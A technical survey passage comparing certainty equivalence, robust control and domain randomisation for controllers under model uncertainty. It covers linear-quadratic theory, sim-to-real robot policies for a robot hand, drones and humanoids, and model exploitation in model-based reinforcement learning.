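Dean and colleagues wanted a guarantee for the whole process, from experiments to cost. Suppose the errors in A and B are at most ε_A and ε_B. Their robust controller's cost then exceeds the optimum by a fraction of at most

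5 (ε_A + ε_B ‖K*‖) H

where ‖K*‖ is the size of the optimal gain and H measures how strongly the optimal closed loop can amplify a disturbance. The bound holds as long as it is at most 1, which means that the cost at most doubles. It is linear in the errors, so it falls only as 1/√N.

They tested the method on a simulated system with three weakly connected states, each growing by about 1% a step without control, and three inputs. The cost function weighted effort a thousand times as heavily as the state. After 60 experiments of six steps each, certainty equivalence stabilized the true system in only about 80 of 100 trials. The designer cannot detect such a failure from the certainty-equivalent calculation alone, although separate stability tests exist. The robust calculation has no solution if the uncertainty is too large, so the designer knows to collect more data.

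When certainty equivalence did stabilize the system, it often had a lower cost than the robust controllers. Two years later, Mania and colleagues explained this by proving that the excess cost of certainty equivalence is at most a constant times ε², where ε bounds the error in both matrices, so the excess cost falls as 1/N. But their guarantee requires a much smaller ε than the guarantee for the robust controllers.

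In the running example, Dean and colleagues' guarantee applies if the error in each coefficient is at most about 0.07, whereas Mania and colleagues' main theorem applies only if both errors are below about 0.0007. The stricter limit comes from the proof, which multiplies many conservative inequalities together. The controller itself tolerates far larger errors. If the estimates are a = 1.17 and b = 0.93, each wrong by 0.07, the certainty-equivalent gain is 0.798 and its cost is only 1.5% above the optimum.

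Mania and colleagues also proved a quadratic bound for controllers that estimate the state from noisy measurements. The bound is consistent with Doyle's finding that such controllers have no guaranteed margins, because its constants depend on the system. A fragile design has a large constant and needs very accurate estimates.

The quadratic bound makes a bigger difference if the controller keeps learning while it runs. Suppose it adds random noise with variance s² to its inputs for T steps to learn. The noise itself adds about T s² to the total cost. The estimation error shrinks to about 1/(s√T), so with certainty equivalence the total excess cost from estimation errors is about T times the square of that error, or 1/s². Setting s² to about 1/√T balances the two costs, and their sum grows as √T. With the linear bound, the sum grows as T^(2/3) at the best balance. Over a million steps, ignoring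 constants, the sum is 10,000 with the linear bound and 1,000 with the quadratic bound.

### Failing by doing too little

Fujinami and colleagues give a one-state example that suggests why certainty equivalence failed so often in Dean and colleagues' test. The true coefficients are a = 1.05 and b = 1, and the weight on effort is again a thousand times the weight on the state. A designer who knows b but estimates a as 1.01 gets a certainty-equivalent gain of 0.042. The true system needs a gain of at least 0.05, so the state grows without limit.

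The controller fails here because its gain is too low. The heavy penalty on effort already keeps the gain close to the minimum needed for stability, and an estimate that is 4% too low pushes it below that minimum, so attenuating the gain would make the problem worse.

A designer can protect against this by choosing the optimal gain for the largest plausible a. If the confidence set runs from 0.95 to 1.07, that gain is 0.142, which stabilizes every system in the set, and its cost on the true system is 7% above the optimum. If the set runs from 0.3 to 1.8, the gain rises to 1.24, which still stabilizes every system in the set, but its cost on the true system is 14 times the optimum.

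Protecting against instability can add less to the cost if the designer doesn't also minimize the worst-case cost. Umenberger and Schön (2019), in *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control*, minimize the cost on the estimated system, as certainty equivalence does, but only over controllers that stabilize every system in the confidence set. Dean and colleagues had already found that similarly prioritizing stability over the worst-case bound in their own method lowered the excess cost by nearly a factor of ten. Mania and colleagues point out that once the estimates are accurate enough, the stability requirement stops mattering and the method reduces to certainty equivalence.

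Umenberger and Schön also allow for learning. Their controller runs for an initial period, and the designer then updates it with the new data. The first controller's inputs are designed to measure only the coefficients whose uncertainty makes certainty equivalence unsafe.

### Gains in the worst runs

Gravell and Summers found that averages can hide most of the benefit of a cautious design. They ran 100,000 simulations of a one-state system with a = b = q = 1, a wind variance of 1 and no penalty on effort. At each of 200 steps, they estimated the model from the data so far, designed one gain by certainty equivalence and another with multiplicative noise, and compared the costs.

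In most runs, the choice of method hardly mattered. But a few data sets produced very poor estimates, and certainty equivalence then had enormous costs. Multiplicative-noise design had costs many orders of magnitude lower until about step 80 in the worst 0.1% of runs, step 40 in the worst 1%, and step 20 in the worst 5%. Its mean cost was also much lower, because the extreme runs dominate the mean. Later, the estimates were good enough that the two methods performed almost identically.

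The formulas for the gain explain the difference. With no penalty on effort, the certainty-equivalent gain is a/b̂, which has no upper limit as the estimate b̂ approaches zero. If the errors in a and b are independent, the multiplicative-noise gain is

a b̂ / (b̂² + V)

which can never exceed a/(2√V). Suppose a is known to be 1, the true b is 1, and an unlucky data set gives b̂ = 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Certainty equivalence sets the gain to 10, so each step reverses the lean and multiplies it by nine. Multiplicative-noise design sets the gain to 0.385, and the lean shrinks by 38% a step.

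This test favors attenuation because, with no penalty on effort, the direction rule for redrawn coefficients gives a smaller gain whenever b is uncertain. Certainty equivalence fails in this system by acting too strongly, unlike in Fujinami and colleagues' example, where it acts too weakly.

Gravell and Summers gave both methods the same prerecorded data so that bad luck would affect them equally. The comparison therefore does not measure how each controller's own inputs affect its learning, including the risk that a cautious controller learns too slowly. They reported qualitatively similar benefits when the controllers learned from their own data, but had too few runs to measure those benefits reliably.

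They also found that the benefits were unclear in some problems with more states, especially early on, when uncertainty was greatest. One difficulty is that early estimates can put the system beyond the uncertainty threshold. The algorithm then scales the variances down until the Riccati equation has a solution, so it understates the uncertainty at this early stage.

### How many experiments each method needs

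Fujinami and colleagues compared certainty equivalence, robust control and domain randomisation by how fast the excess cost falls once data are plentiful, and by how many experiments are needed before that rate applies.

For certainty equivalence, the excess cost falls as

(1/N) tr(H F⁻¹)

where F is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how much one experiment reveals about each coefficient, and H now stands for a matrix of sensitivities, which measures how much errors in the coefficients raise the cost. The trace, tr, adds up the contributions from all directions of error. Andrew Wagenmaker and colleagues had shown in 2021 that no method can achieve a faster rate, apart from constant factors.

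Domain randomisation achieves the same rate if the designer chooses the distribution well. A narrow distribution gives the best bound when data are plentiful but offers little protection when they are scarce. Fujinami and colleagues therefore spread the distribution evenly over the whole confidence set, which shrinks as data accumulate. A much wider distribution would slow the rate.

For robust control, they improved the known rate from 1/√N to 1/N, so the linear bound of 2017 had been too pessimistic. But the bound on the excess cost is now

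(1/N) d ‖H F⁻¹‖

where d is the number of unknown coefficients and ‖H F⁻¹‖ is roughly the contribution of the most harmful direction of error. Robust control's bound treats every direction as if it were the worst. With 18 unknown coefficients, it can be up to about 18 times as large as the bound for certainty equivalence if one direction dominates, and about the same if all directions matter equally.

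The three methods rank differently by the number of experiments needed before these bounds hold. That number grows with the size of P, the solution of the Riccati equation, which is large for systems that are hard to control. The table gives the factor by which the number differs between methods, omitting constants and terms common to all three. Its last two columns apply the formulas to systems with b = q = r = 1.

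| Method | Factor in the number of experiments | Running example, a = 1.1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | ‖P‖¹⁰ | 308 | 1.9 million |
| Domain randomisation | ‖P‖¹¹ × max(1, ‖B‖)¹⁶ | 547 | 7.9 million |
| Robust control | ‖P‖⁴ or 1/r², whichever is larger | 10 if r is not small | 322 if r is not small |

In the last row, r is a radius, not the effort penalty. It measures how far the coefficients can vary while the optimal gain for one plausible system still stabilizes the others.

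These numbers of experiments are sufficient but can be far more than necessary. For the example with a = 1.05, a general formula guarantees a radius r of only 2 × 10⁻¹³, which would make 1/r² about 10²⁵. A direct check shows that r is at least 0.75, so 1/r² is below 2.

The numerical comparison used Dean and colleagues' three-state system and 500 random data sets. Robust control and domain randomisation both needed fewer experiments than certainty equivalence to stabilise the system. With more data, domain randomisation caught up with certainty equivalence, while robust control improved more slowly. The variance-squared argument predicts that domain randomisation will catch up, because its gain approaches the certainty-equivalent one in proportion to the variance. Fujinami and colleagues plotted medians and quartiles, which don't show how each method performs in its worst runs.

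Theory explains only part of this result. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that domain randomisation needs fewer experiments than certainty equivalence but more than robust control. Their bound, however, ranks domain randomisation last of the three, because they could not rule out a gain that does well on most of the sampled systems but very badly near the true one. They also conjecture that robust control's slower improvement is unavoidable, but have no lower bound to prove it. Their theorems assume that the true system is linear, with coefficients that can be learned from enough data.

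Robust control also requires much more computation, even for linear systems whose state the controller can measure exactly. Certainty equivalence and domain randomisation can both use gradient descent, which extends more easily to large or nonlinear systems.

### Searching for one gain that suits many systems

The 2025 comparison used gradient descent to find the domain-randomised gain, starting from the certainty-equivalent gain. At each step, the algorithm ignored any sampled system that the current gain failed to stabilise, because the cost for that system is infinite. This method worked in the experiments but was not guaranteed to find the best gain.

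Later work proved guarantees for related algorithms. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* proves that gradient descent finds the best gain for the sample if the sampled systems are similar enough. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, draw new systems at every step instead of reusing a fixed sample. With suitable settings, this also converges to the best gain, and the resulting controllers are better and vary less between runs. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) describes an alternative that evaluates the current gain on every sampled system, then combines the improvements computed for each system using weights that depend on how much that system's state varies.

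If the plausible systems differ too much, no fixed gain works for all of them. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give an example in which b = 1 and a is either 1.1 or −1.1. The two cases need gains of opposite sign. But a controller that remembers the previous state can set

u(t) = −0.21 x(t−1)

which stabilizes both. Without control, either system multiplies its state by 1.21 over two steps, whatever the sign of a, so a correction based on the earlier state points in the right direction for both.

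They also simulated ten pendulums balanced upright, with masses and lengths drawn at random from 0.5 to 5. Their algorithm lengthens the controller's memory whenever progress stalls. The cost began to fall substantially only once the controller used the five most recent states. But more memory does not help if the sign of b is unknown because, as Rantzer also noted, no fixed linear controller can stabilize the system for both signs.

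Their proof that gradient descent converges requires the sampled systems to be similar, and this requirement becomes stricter as memory grows. The proof therefore doesn't yet explain the main advantage of memory, which is that one controller can handle very different systems.

### Few data and many

How much data is enough depends on the system. Anastasios Tsiamis and colleagues proved in 2022 that for some linear systems, the number of experiments needed to find a stabilizing controller grows exponentially with the number of states. This can happen when a system has fewer inputs than states, so that an input reaches some states only through a long chain of others. Certainty equivalence may become nearly optimal for such a system with enough data, but a designer may never be able to collect that much.

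In the running example, by contrast, a modest amount of data is enough. If the estimate of b is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.125, the true value would have to be almost seven standard deviations lower for the certainty-equivalent gain to fail.

The system with a = 1.05 and a heavy penalty on effort tolerates much less estimation error. Certainty equivalence destabilizes it whenever the estimate of a is below about 1.016. The table compares certainty equivalence with a safety margin, which uses the gain that would be optimal if a were two standard deviations above its estimate. It assumes that estimation errors are normally distributed.

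| Standard deviation of the estimate of a | Relative amount of data | Failure probability, certainty equivalence | Failure probability with the margin | Extra cost of the margin if the estimate is exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1 | 13% | 0.08% | 38% |
| 0.015 | 4 | 1.1% | 0.001% | 14% |
| 0.0075 | 16 | 0.0002% | practically zero | 4% |

With the least data, the margin prevents about one failure in eight, which is easily worth a 38% higher running cost if a failure destroys the machine. With 16 times as much data, it prevents about two failures in a million, and the designer has to decide whether those failures would be severe enough to justify a 4% higher cost in all the other runs. In this system the margin always means a larger gain, from about 0.11 with an exact estimate to 0.21 in the first row.

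## Robot policies trained across randomised simulators

A walking robot's controller is usually a neural policy, a network that turns sensor readings into commands for a dozen or more motors. It has no single gain for a designer to adjust, and no single linear model describes a robot whose feet keep making and breaking contact with the ground. Roboticists mostly train such policies in simulation, because trial and error on a real robot is slow and could damage it. The simulator's masses, friction and motor strengths are point estimates, and a policy trained on those values alone may fail on the real machine. The usual remedy is to vary the simulator during training rather than scale down the finished policy's commands. This is domain randomisation applied to neural networks, and the training algorithm then determines how strongly the policy should act.

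### A different robot in every episode

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, described an early version of the method for a robot arm. They gave each uncertain parameter a range, such as a quarter to four times the default mass for each link of the arm.

The policy trains in short simulated runs called episodes. At the start of each episode, the software draws a new value for every mass, friction and damping coefficient and keeps them fixed until the episode ends, so each episode simulates a different robot. The policy acts for 100 steps, about four seconds, and receives a reward at each step. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected total reward. After about 100 million steps, the researchers froze the weights and ran the policy on the real arm.

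The objective is the same as for linear systems, with a neural policy in place of the gain matrix and a reward in place of the cost:

maximize the average of R(π; μ) over μ drawn from D

where π is the policy, μ is a complete set of simulator parameters, D is the distribution they come from, and R is the expected total reward in an episode. The policy never receives μ as an input. A second network, which estimates future rewards and has no role after training, does receive it, which makes the estimates more accurate.

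A simulated motor that is 20% too weak stays too weak for the whole episode, as it would on a real robot, so a policy with memory can identify which robot it is controlling. It could not if the simulator redrew the motor's strength at every step. In the running example, where b is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the best fixed gain recovers only 11% of the loss from not knowing b. A controller with memory could eventually identify b and recover nearly all of the rest.

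Attenuation would make little difference at the ranges some roboticists use. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, trained policies for a humanoid robot. Their standard randomisation varied link masses and ground friction by ±40%, delays by up to 10 milliseconds, and the motor constant by ±20%. The motor constant multiplies the commanded torque, so it corresponds to b. A uniform range of ±20% gives v = 0.013, for which Brainard's formula would reduce the input by only 1.3%.

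### Pushing a puck

In Peng and colleagues' experiment, a seven-joint robot arm had to push a puck to within 7 cm of a random target. They randomised 95 parameters and made little effort to calibrate the simulator, whose joint movements differed visibly from the real arm's. The table compares four policies. The policy with a learned memory uses a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next.

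| Policy | Success in randomised simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised, learned memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Randomised, last eight states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomised, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Not randomised, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomisation clearly turned a failing policy into a useful one. The benefit of memory is less certain, because the success rates of 89% with memory and 67% without it have standard errors of 6 and 14 percentage points. The policy with learned memory also succeeded in 91% of trials, without further training, when the researchers attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which changed how it slid.

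Peng and colleagues then trained policies, each with one kind of variation switched off. Success on the real arm fell to 64% with fixed link masses and 48% with fixed puck friction. It fell furthest when they fixed the duration of each action (29%) or removed the sensor noise (25%), both of which otherwise changed at every step.

So consistent errors were only part of the problem. In linear-quadratic control, sensor noise affects how the controller estimates the state but not the gain it applies to that estimate. A neural policy has to learn estimation and control together, so its training has to include even noise that would leave the optimal gain unchanged.

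### A robot hand with growing ranges

Choosing dozens of ranges by hand takes a lot of tuning. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI automated the choice in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Training started with a single simulator calibrated to the real hand. The algorithm repeatedly set one parameter to the edge of its current range and measured the policy's performance there. It widened the range if performance was above a threshold and narrowed it if performance was below a second, lower threshold.

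The researchers first tested this on a simpler task, turning a block in the hand to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, took too long or reached 50 targets in a row. Each policy had ten trials on the real hand. The widths in the table are geometric averages over all the parameters, relative to the narrowest set.

| Ranges in training | Relative width | Training time | Mean successes, simulation | Mean successes, real hand |
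|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, small | 1 | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | 2.1 | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 2.7 | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, very large | 3.3 | longer, with more computing power | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, largest | 3.6 | longer, with more computing power | 46.7 | 32.0 |
| Chosen by hand | at most 1.7 | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |

Policies trained with wider ranges did better on the real robot hand at every stage, but they had also trained for longer. The fairest comparison is between the policy trained with large automatic ranges and the one trained with manually chosen ranges, because both had the same network and training time. They performed about equally well in a simulation that used the manual ranges, but the policy trained with automatic ranges achieved five times as many successes on the real hand.

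Careful tuning can be fragile. A policy from the team's earlier work averaged 18.8 successes on the original set-up but only 4.0 when the researchers reran it after modifying the hand.

For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software chose the moves and the policy carried them out. Solving a full scramble took 43 flips and rotations. The best policy averaged 26.8 and completed the sequence in two of ten trials, whereas a policy trained with hand-picked randomisation ranges averaged 1.8. The best policy had trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience, so randomisation alone did not produce Akkaya and colleagues' result.

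Policies that faced wide ranges from the beginning also took much longer to learn the block task. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) describes a similar schedule for simulated walking robots, in which every range starts at zero width. The ranges grow by 1% of their final width whenever the robot completes an episode without falling and roughly keeps to the commanded speed, and otherwise shrink by 1%.

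### What the memory stores

Akkaya and colleagues tested whether the recurrent memory in the hand's policy stored the physical parameters of the current hand and cube. They ran 10,000 simulated trials of 50 cube flips each. The average flip took about 5.6 seconds at first and about 4 seconds later, although the network's weights never changed.

Erasing the memory after the tenth flip slowed the next flip, and the policy then sped up again. This alone would not prove much, since the memory could also hold short-term information such as how the cube was moving. The researchers therefore kept the memory and redrew the physical parameters. Flips again slowed for a while, and the policy failed more often than it did after losing its memory, as one would expect if the memory held information about the old parameters that was now misleading. When the researchers disabled a joint mid-trial, the policy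 partly adapted but never performed as well as with an intact hand.

They also trained a small network to predict from the memory whether a parameter was above or below its average. At the start of an episode, its predictions were little better than guesses. Within ten simulated seconds, accuracy for the cube's size rose above 80%. Accuracy for its mass stayed at roughly 50% to 60%, perhaps because mass matters less for these tasks.

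The policy therefore identifies some parameters while it works, without being explicitly programmed to. Fujinami and colleagues point out that domain randomisation comes close to dual control if the policy can use its history in any way. Training rewards the whole episode, so it can favour an early action that slightly reduces immediate reward but reveals useful information. The hand experiments show that the policy learns from its movements, but leave open whether it chooses any of them to gain information.

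Memory doesn't always help in practice. In *Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoids with Current Feedback* (2023), a policy trained across randomised simulators, without memory, did best in every test on the real robot. A policy given a short history of observations did about as well at stepping in place. The researchers did not test their recurrent policy on the robot because it might have been too slow to run in real time.

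### When wider ranges slow the robot

Roboticists often say that overly wide randomisation ranges make policies too cautious, but few have measured the effect on real machines at several widths. The clearest test used racing drones. Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, estimated the parameters of a 3-inch and a 5-inch drone from flight data. They trained policies with every parameter varying by 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% around its estimate, and another policy on ranges that covered both drones. The table shows averages over three 12-second flights around a course of square gates.

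| Range in training | 3-inch drone: gates passed | Mean speed (m/s) | 5-inch drone: gates passed | Mean speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6.5 | 10 | 7.3 |
| ±10% | 39 | 7.1 | 46 | 8.7 |
| ±20% | 35 | 6.5 | 48 | 8.1 |
| ±30% | 37 | 6.4 | 42 | 7.0 |
| Both drones | 31 | 6.4 | 46 | 7.8 |

Without randomisation, the policy for the smaller drone passed 46 gates in simulation but only about six in reality. A randomisation range of ±10% closed most of this gap and gave the highest speeds in real flight. Widening the range to ±30% reduced the mean speed by about 10% on the smaller drone and 19% on the larger one.

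Brainard's formula would predict a much smaller effect. A uniform range of ±30% gives v = 0.03, which reduces the input by only 3%. But the drones' reward is far from quadratic. Colliding or missing a gate ends the episode, and a collision also carries a ten-point penalty. A policy therefore earns more reward by flying slowly enough to keep even the simulated drone that is hardest to control on course, although the typical drone could fly faster.

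Range width alone doesn't explain the results either. On the 5-inch drone, the policy for both drones flew faster than the ±30% policy, although most of its ranges were wider. This may be because the faster policy trained on simulated drones with four roughly matched motors, whereas the ±30% scheme varied each motor's coefficients separately, which produced lopsided drones. The overview *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that implausible combinations of parameters can cause a policy to learn the wrong behaviour.

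Ferede and colleagues also tried giving the policy up to three past states or actions and found no clear improvement in simulation. But giving it the true parameters didn't help either, so the policy may not have learned to use the extra information. This makes their result weak evidence that memory doesn't help.

The hand benefited from every increase in range width, while the drones were fastest at ±10%. Several differences between the tasks could explain this. The drones' parameters came from real flights, so a narrow range was probably enough to cover the remaining error, whereas Akkaya and colleagues calibrated only roughly for the cube. The hand's policy also had a memory, and its success depended on not dropping the object rather than on speed. The automatic method also stopped widening a range when performance at its edge fell too low.

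Randomising a simulator over a wide range won't help if the range leaves out the kind of error that matters. Cha and colleagues compared standard randomisation with a method that adds state-dependent forces to the simulated robot. They gave a small neural network new random weights at the start of each episode, and its output altered the joint torques by up to 50 newton-metres throughout the episode. On an ordinary laboratory floor, both methods produced similar walking on the real humanoid. On a soft gym mat 6 cm thick, the robot fell with every policy trained by standard randomisation and stayed upright with every policy trained by the new method. Standard randomisation had varied the ground's friction but not its softness.

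### Narrowing the ranges with real data

A designer can avoid wide ranges by collecting data first. Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, did this with a four-legged robot carrying a 4.7 kg load, about a third of its own weight. They recorded the robot moving under existing policies, then searched for the masses, inertias and motor parameters with which the simulator best reproduced the recordings. Next, they used Fisher information, which also appears in the theory of linear systems, to choose a sequence of commands that would minimise the remaining errors. They ran those commands on the robot, refined the estimates and trained the final policy on the improved simulator.

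On precise jumps and other movements, this approach outperformed the baselines by 42% to 63%. The tasks favoured an accurate model because the robot could not measure its overall position and so could not correct accumulated drift. The commands in the second round are a form of probing, but they come before the final policy is trained, so learning doesn't interfere with the task as it does in dual control.

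Sobanbabu and colleagues also had to model a nonlinearity in the motors. At high commands, a real motor delivers less torque than the controller requests, so the effective control coefficient shrinks as the input grows. If a policy is trained on an ideal motor, its strongest actions will produce less torque on the real robot than they did in training.

For precise or fast tasks, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends measuring the important parameters as accurately as is practical, then randomising over the remaining uncertainty. This matches the advice for linear systems, where the best distribution shrinks as data accumulate. If the real robot lies far outside the training ranges, *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) proposes fitting a model to a limited batch of real data and continuing to train the policy inside that model.

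### What the linear theory can prove

Domain randomisation usually relies on policy-gradient methods, which change the policy's weights in small steps that improve average performance. The convergence proof for linear controllers in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* sets a strict limit on how different the plausible systems can be. No two may differ by more than

1 / (500,000 τ tr(P)^5.5)

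where P is the Riccati solution and τ is the size of B or 1, whichever is larger. In the running example this limit is about 0.00000009. The ranges that roboticists use are millions of times wider. The limit probably reflects the proof more than the method, because the researchers found no case in which the algorithm failed to converge unless no single gain could stabilize all the systems.

The same work also removes the need for a starting gain that stabilizes every sampled system. The algorithm starts with a heavily discounted version of the problem. In the running example, even a gain of zero has a finite cost if the discount factor is below 0.83. The algorithm improves the gain for this version, raises the discount factor slightly, and repeats until there is no discounting. The robot-hand team also started with an easier problem, but they created it by narrowing the ranges.

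Fujinami and colleagues note that no general procedure can determine how much memory a controller needs to stabilize three or more systems, so their algorithm lengthens the memory gradually. They also compared two kinds of memory on a system whose a is either 2 or −2. A controller that applies fixed weights to its five most recent states reached a lower cost, in fewer iterations, than one with a more flexible internal state. Flexible memory may therefore be harder to train even in a linear problem with one state, which could partly explain why it gives disappointing results on some robots.

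None of these theorems covers neural policies, changing contacts with the ground or rewards that stop when the robot falls. They give a reason to expect policy gradients to work when the simulated robots are similar, but they don't guarantee it for any robot described here.

### Are the resulting policies more cautious?

Comparisons of torque or motor voltage between policies trained with and without randomisation are hard to find, so speed often has to stand in for the size of the actions. It is a poor substitute, because a drone that flies slowly may still correct its course sharply. Several of the drone's uncertain coefficients multiply its speed, so flying slowly also limits the effect of errors in them. In the linear problem, this corresponds to keeping the state small, which can require a larger gain.

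The humanoid results are also hard to interpret. In one simulated test with a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s, policies trained with standard randomisation walked at only 0.42 m/s, compared with 0.83 m/s for Cha and colleagues' method. This looks timid, but the shortfall of 0.38 m/s is hard to reconcile with another test at the same top speed, in which the standard policies' typical error was 0.20 m/s. On the real robot, both methods followed a command of 0.5 m/s about equally well.

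*Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* reports a more direct test on a real pendulum balanced on a motor-driven arm. The controllers are linear, so their gains can be compared. The researchers deliberately used poor estimates of the pendulum's mass and length, 0.05 and 0.2, when the true values were 0.024 and 0.129. They designed one controller as if these estimates were exact and the other by domain randomisation over ranges centred on them, so any difference between the two comes from the spread of those ranges.

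| Gain on | Certainty equivalence | Domain randomisation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm angle | −0.37 | −0.41 | 1.11 |
| Pendulum angle | 27.45 | 31.62 | 1.15 |
| Arm speed | −0.51 | −0.66 | 1.29 |
| Pendulum speed | 2.44 | 2.97 | 1.22 |

Every gain is larger with randomisation. If the pendulum leans by 10° and everything else is at rest, the certainty-equivalent controller applies 4.8 volts and the randomised one applies 5.5. In nine of ten trials, the randomised controller kept the pendulum upright and the arm within 90° of its centre for ten seconds. The certainty-equivalent controller never did both, although it kept the pendulum upright nine times. The randomised controller may have used less voltage overall, since a pendulum that stays closer to upright needs less correction.

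## Neural policies optimised inside learned models

Engineers built the simulators for those robots from known physics and left a few dozen parameters uncertain. When no such simulator exists, a neural network can learn one from recorded data by predicting the next state from the current state and action. A second network, the policy, then trains on long chains of these predictions. Researchers call this model-based reinforcement learning.

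Treating the learned model as exact is certainty equivalence with thousands of network weights in place of a and b. In a linear system with enough data, this does almost no harm, because the benefit of allowing for uncertainty shrinks with the square of the variance. That argument depends on four conditions, all of which can fail with neural networks: model errors that stay small wherever the controller takes the system, a quadratic cost, a usable estimate of the variance, and a loop that damps small mistakes.

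### Optimisation finds the errors

Suppose a designer scores 100 options whose true value is zero, and each score has an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best score will be about 2.5 on average. It would be about 1.5 with 10 options and 3.9 with 10,000, so the more options the designer searches, the more the best score overestimates the true value.

If all the scores are equally noisy, the designer should expect the top-scoring option to do worse than its score, but has no reason to choose a different one. That changes when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose 90 familiar options are each worth 1 and their scores have typical errors of 0.1, while ten unfamiliar options are each worth 0 and their scores have typical errors of 1. An unfamiliar option will then get the top score about two-thirds of the time.

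Over-optimism is mild in the linear problem. If b in the running example is equally likely to be 0.75 or 1.25, a designer who assumes b = 1 predicts a cost of 1.77, and the average true cost is 1.90. The policy is just a gain and the model has only two coefficients, so there is little room for the policy to benefit from model errors. But a neural network model's errors vary across the state space, and training can push the policy towards regions where they inflate its predicted reward, a problem called model exploitation.

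*Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) describes a procedure that alternates between collecting data with the current policy, refitting the model and improving the policy inside the model. With a single network as the model, a simulated swimming robot's predicted performance rose during policy training while its real performance fell. The usual checks against overfitting, such as testing the model on held-out data, are not enough here because they measure accuracy on states like those in the data, and policy training moves the robot to other states.

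Their remedy was an ensemble of networks that learn from the same data but start from different random weights and see the data in a different order. At each imagined step, one network chosen at random predicts the next state. Training stops when fewer than 70% of the networks predict that the policy is still improving. Performance rose as the ensemble grew from one network to 5, 10 and 20. The method matched algorithms that learn without a model while using about a hundredth of the data.

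Averaging the networks' predictions did not work as well. When Kurutach and colleagues used the ensemble's mean or median as the next state, performance on a running robot called HalfCheetah rose and then fell again. An average is still a point estimate, and a policy can exploit it. Keeping one network for a whole imagined episode also left some room for exploitation. Switching networks frequently seems to help because the policy then has no consistent error to rely on. For linear systems with fixed coefficients, the advice is instead to keep one draw of the errors throughout, because redrawing at every step misrepresents them.

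Kurutach and colleagues tried stopping policy training as soon as performance on the real task stopped improving. This did worse than using the ensemble's vote to decide when to stop. They call the real-task check over-cautious, because the policy explored too little and the model then learned from poor data.

Better networks have not eliminated model exploitation. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes training a walking policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, inside a learned model. Without a penalty on uncertainty, the policy earned more reward in the learned model but visited states where the model was less certain. A larger penalty lowered that reward and narrowed the gap between performance in the learned model and performance in simulation.

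### PILCO with and without its uncertainty

PILCO, which Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen introduced in 2011, models the dynamics with a Gaussian process, which predicts both a mean next state and a variance that grows away from the data. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015) compares PILCO with a version that keeps the mean but discards the model's variance. After at most 37.5 seconds of practice, each had to swing up a pole hanging from a cart and balance it. The full method succeeded 94.52% of the time, and the mean-only version never did.

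The failure of PILCO's mean-only version makes as strong a case against point estimates as any result in this field, but exploitation of model errors was probably not the cause. PILCO starts with random actions, which rarely bring the pole near the top, so the model has to extrapolate to the states that matter. The mean-only version predicts essentially arbitrary paths that end far from the target. The cost function is almost flat there, so small changes to the policy barely change the predicted cost, the search has no direction to follow, and learning never starts.

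PILCO also treats its model uncertainty as independent noise at every step, although errors in the model persist from step to step. According to *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, this can understate the uncertainty.

### When additive noise matters

Certainty equivalence can fail even with a perfect model if the cost is far from quadratic. Suppose a robot aims at a point u near a cliff and lands at u plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The cliff is at 1, and the robot receives a reward of u if it lands at or below 1 and loses 10 if it lands beyond 1. The noise is purely additive, and the robot knows everything else exactly.

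Certainty equivalence replaces the noise by its mean of zero and aims at 1. Half of all landings then go over the edge, for an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5. For any aim u, the expected reward is

(u + 10) Φ((1 − u)/0.1) − 10

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. The best aim is about 0.73, which is worth 0.69 and goes over the edge about 0.3% of the time. If the noise doubles to 0.2, the best aim falls to 0.51 and its worth to 0.44. In a linear-quadratic problem, doubling the wind would have left the gain alone.

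Uncertainty calls for less effort when overshooting carries the large penalty, and more when falling short does. Suppose the robot must instead jump a gap of width 1, with a cost of u for effort and a further 10 if it falls short. Certainty equivalence sets u to exactly 1, which has an expected cost of 6. The best choice is 1.27, or 27% more effort, which lowers the expected cost to about 1.3. For the racing drones that slowed down to avoid hitting gates, the large penalty was for overshooting.

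PILCO's cost function shows another effect. It is roughly quadratic near the target but levels off at 1 far away:

c = 1 − exp(−d² / (2 s²))

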